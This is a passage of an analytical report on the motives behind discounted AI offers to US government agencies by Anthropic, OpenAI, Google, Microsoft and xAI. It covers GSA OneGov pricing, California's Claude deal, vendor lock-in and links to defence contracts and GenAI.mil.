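Anthropic has more to gain from the effect on its other customers. It warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*). If the dispute cost Anthropic 1% of its commercial sales, it would lose about as much as it earns from all governments. An agreement with GSA lets its salespeople tell a nervous bank or hospital that most of the federal government can still buy Claude.

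The government also regulates Anthropic, and can hurt it that way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, but the company warned investors that something similar could happen again. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for its share offering.

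Anthropic therefore has good reason to want allies in government, but there is little evidence that discounts win them. President Trump banned Claude more than six months after Anthropic began offering it to agencies for $1. Anthropic also risked a defence contract worth up to $200 million rather than drop its last two restrictions on military use, so political standing was not its highest priority.

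The date of the new discount doesn't help decide between these explanations. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October and announced the GSA agreement the next day. The agreement may have reassured investors, but Anthropic needed a new offer that week whether or not it was selling shares, because the $1 offer was due to expire on 31 October and OpenAI had announced its own replacement almost seven weeks earlier.

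Anthropic gives a public-service reason for the discount. It wrote that government organisations usually have "tight budgets" and "long procurement cycles", and that the agreement lets them start without a large upfront commitment. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That legal status allows Anthropic to give up some profit to help governments, but doesn't oblige it to.

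### The California deal

On 29 June 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California's state agencies could buy Claude at 50% off "per seat" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Cities and counties got the same discount, and Anthropic added free training and technical help from its developers. The later GSA discount is 40% off tokens rather than seats.

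A Californian city can now choose between the two, and the cheaper one depends on how Anthropic bills for them. Suppose a seat normally costs $20 a month and Anthropic charges list price for usage on top. Under the state deal, the city would pay $10 plus the full cost of usage. If the GSA offer also included the $20 fee, the city would pay $20 plus 60% of the cost of usage. The two bills are equal when usage at list price reaches $25 a month:

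**$10 + $25 = $20 + (0.6 × $25) = $35**

The state deal is cheaper below $25, and the GSA discount is cheaper above it. But if the GSA offer has no fee per user, it is always cheaper in this example. The state deal could be better even for heavy users if its seat price includes a generous amount of usage, so it makes sense for a city to get both quotes.

Winning users early explains the California deal better than matching rivals does, since Anthropic offered training and developers' time along with the low price. Claude was also the first AI productivity tool on the state's new purchasing portal, and OpenAI didn't announce its own discount for states until September.

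California's chief information officer, Chris Given, also wanted the best possible price for a tool he expected staff to use more. He told Politico that many departments would switch their usage to the new contract, "and that's very much our intent", PYMNTS reports. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) adds that buying together saves departments from a lengthy procurement process. California is using the same argument as GSA, and it risks the same dependence if most departments settle on Claude before the portal offers them much else.

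Anthropic's political motives are harder to judge. California regulates AI companies, and Newsom has signed a law on the most advanced models, so Anthropic benefits from good relations with the state. But Newsom is a prominent Democrat, and the deal came while the Trump administration was restricting Anthropic's models. The Washington Examiner called this a "politically charged moment" in *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI*. Anthropic might have waited if it had cared only about favour in Washington.

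Anthropic may also have wanted customers the President can't order to leave. His February ban applied to federal agencies, so California could ignore it. This would help explain why Anthropic extended its GSA discount to states and cities, although OpenAI had already done the same with its own discount. Neither Anthropic nor California has given this as a reason. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the company felt "a real responsibility to our home state".

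California is also valuable as a reference customer, one that a company can cite when selling to others. The state named several departments that use Claude, including the Department of Motor Vehicles, which wants to shorten waiting times, and the Department of Health Care Services, which runs the country's largest Medicaid programme. Named customers are much more useful in sales than anonymous ones, such as the "US state IT director" in Anthropic's announcement of its GSA discount. That announcement gave six examples of government employees' work with Claude but named only one government, Utah.

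### OpenAI

OpenAI was the first to charge $1 and the first to stop, so it wasn't matching anyone's OneGov price either time. It may have been trying to get ahead of rivals it expected to follow, which would be hard to tell apart from trying to win users early.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a public-service reason in August 2025, saying that one of the best ways to make AI work for everyone was to put it "in the hands of the people serving our country". Government Executive reports that OpenAI also set up a community for government users and promised not to train its models on federal employees' prompts or the answers they received. That promise makes it unlikely that OpenAI was giving ChatGPT away to get government data.

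OpenAI's 60-day limit on free use of its advanced models suggests that it also had a commercial motive. A company interested only in public service would have had little reason to let staff get used to its best models and then start charging for them. But those models are expensive to run, and OpenAI may just have wanted to limit its losses.

OpenAI replaced its per-user fee with token pricing in 2026. Since then, it has earned very little from ordinary users, but it benefits if they start using agents. This pricing is consistent with a plan to spread ChatGPT widely and profit from heavy use.

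Alternatively, OpenAI may have made the change simply to charge governments the way it charges everyone else, with a discount to get GSA's agreement. Wilkinson notes that usage-based pricing has rapidly replaced seat-based pricing in private companies.

OpenAI announced its discount at a good time to win customers from rivals. The Claude and Gemini offers were due to expire at the end of that month, as Robles (2026) points out in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*. Agencies that didn't know what Claude or Gemini would cost in October could get a discount on ChatGPT until the end of 2028. But the $1 ChatGPT offer expired on the same day as those offers, so OpenAI had to announce something by then anyway.

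Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI promised GSA most-favoured pricing. If so, that is some evidence that OpenAI does not plan to exploit agencies. But the promise would end with the agreement, and by 2029 agencies may depend on ChatGPT much more than they do now.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has other products to sell to agencies besides its chatbot, Gemini. GSA lists the 47-cent price for Gemini in the same OneGov entry as 20% off Google's own cloud services, and says the entry builds on the earlier Google Workspace discount. Google also offers an average of 59% off a set of security products.

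These related products can be worth far more than an AI subscription. If the Department of Transportation's five-year, $89 million Workspace contract covers about 50,000 employees, Google will receive roughly $350 per employee per year. If cheap access to Gemini helped Google win even a few such contracts, the revenue could pay for a lot of free use elsewhere. There is no public evidence that Gemini influenced the Transportation contract.

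A company with other products to sell can afford to give its AI away for longer. That could explain why Google has kept its price at 47 cents while OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell AI, have moved to token pricing. But xAI and Perplexity have no office software to sell, and they still charge less than a dollar. Google's short extensions also look more like indecision, or a slow negotiation with GSA, than a settled plan to use Gemini to sell Workspace.

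GSA's list doesn't require agencies to buy cloud services or Workspace to get the Gemini offer. Google seems to be relying on agencies that like Gemini to consider its other products.

Microsoft's offer is a clearer case of selling related products. Copilot, which is free for the first year, works inside the Microsoft office programs that agencies already pay for. GSA's list also includes 25% off Microsoft's G5 licence, 70% off upgrading to it from G3, and a "multi-year blended discount" on G5 and Copilot. An agency that gets used to Copilot during the free year will have another reason to keep the Microsoft licence that Copilot depends on. The blended discount may also make it hard to tell what the agency pays for Copilot after the free year.

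G5 is the licence Microsoft used for its free security upgrades in 2021, which former salespeople said were meant to be hard to remove. Nobody has produced similar evidence about Copilot, so the terms show only that Microsoft is selling the products together. It is fairly safe to infer that Microsoft expects the free year to lead to paid renewals.

### xAI

At 42 cents, Grok is the cheapest of the four companies' products, but the lower price was probably useful mainly for publicity. xAI's promise to send engineers was worth much more to agencies, and it suggests that the company wanted them to build Grok into their work.

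xAI agreed in September 2025 to keep its price until March 2027, so the price's duration is little evidence of what the company intends now. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI hasn't reached the end of its first offer, so it hasn't had to reveal what it will charge afterwards.

There is little evidence of civilian demand for Grok. Employees at the Office of Personnel Management can use it, but they also have ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. GSA hasn't published how many of its OneGov orders were for Grok. If few people use it, the low price costs xAI almost nothing. The company may also hope to sell agencies the upgraded version they would need for sensitive data.

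Political standing is a more plausible motive for SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, than for most AI companies. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, Deccan Chronicle reports. It sells rocket launches and satellite services to the government, so damaged relations would cost it far more than Grok could earn from civilian agencies.

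However, xAI set its price five months before SpaceX bought it. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so he may have had SpaceX's interests in mind, but nothing in the offer shows this. A cheap chatbot is also unlikely to influence who gets a launch contract.

### Defence contracts and GenAI.mil

All four companies were selling to the military before they made their civilian offers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave each of them a separate contract worth up to $200 million, though they may receive much less.

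| Company | On GenAI.mil | Civilian price, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 40% off tokens |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil, since August 2026 | 50% off tokens |
| Google | Gemini, since December 2025 | $0.47 per agency |
| xAI | Grok for Government, since August 2026 | $0.42 per agency |

The defence contracts came before the nominal-price offers, so the companies didn't need to offer cheap civilian access to win them. They may have hoped that the offers would help with later military work. GenAI.mil is a much larger opportunity than any single civilian agency. It is open to about 3 million people, and more than 1.7 million had used it by the time ChatGPT and Grok joined, according to Jamison's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026).

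If companies discount for civilian agencies partly to win military business, Anthropic, which the military has excluded, should have the least reason to do so, and its discount is the smallest of the four. But OpenAI still charges half its list price even though it is on GenAI.mil, while Google and xAI charge almost nothing, so military access isn't the only factor. With only four companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

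The money in the 2025 contracts is also small for Anthropic now. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the full $200 million equals about 26 hours of revenue. The contract mattered more in July 2025, when the company was much smaller, and it may have been most valuable as proof that the military trusted Claude.

Security approvals gained in one part of the government can help a company sell to another. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are both approved at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department standard for sensitive unclassified information, which would probably reassure a cautious civilian agency. When ChatGPT joined the platform, OpenAI's head of government sales, Joseph Larson, emphasised safeguards and human judgment, which would also appeal to such an agency.

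Some Claude models on Amazon's government cloud are also authorised at Impact Level 5, but the Defense Department has not lifted its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.
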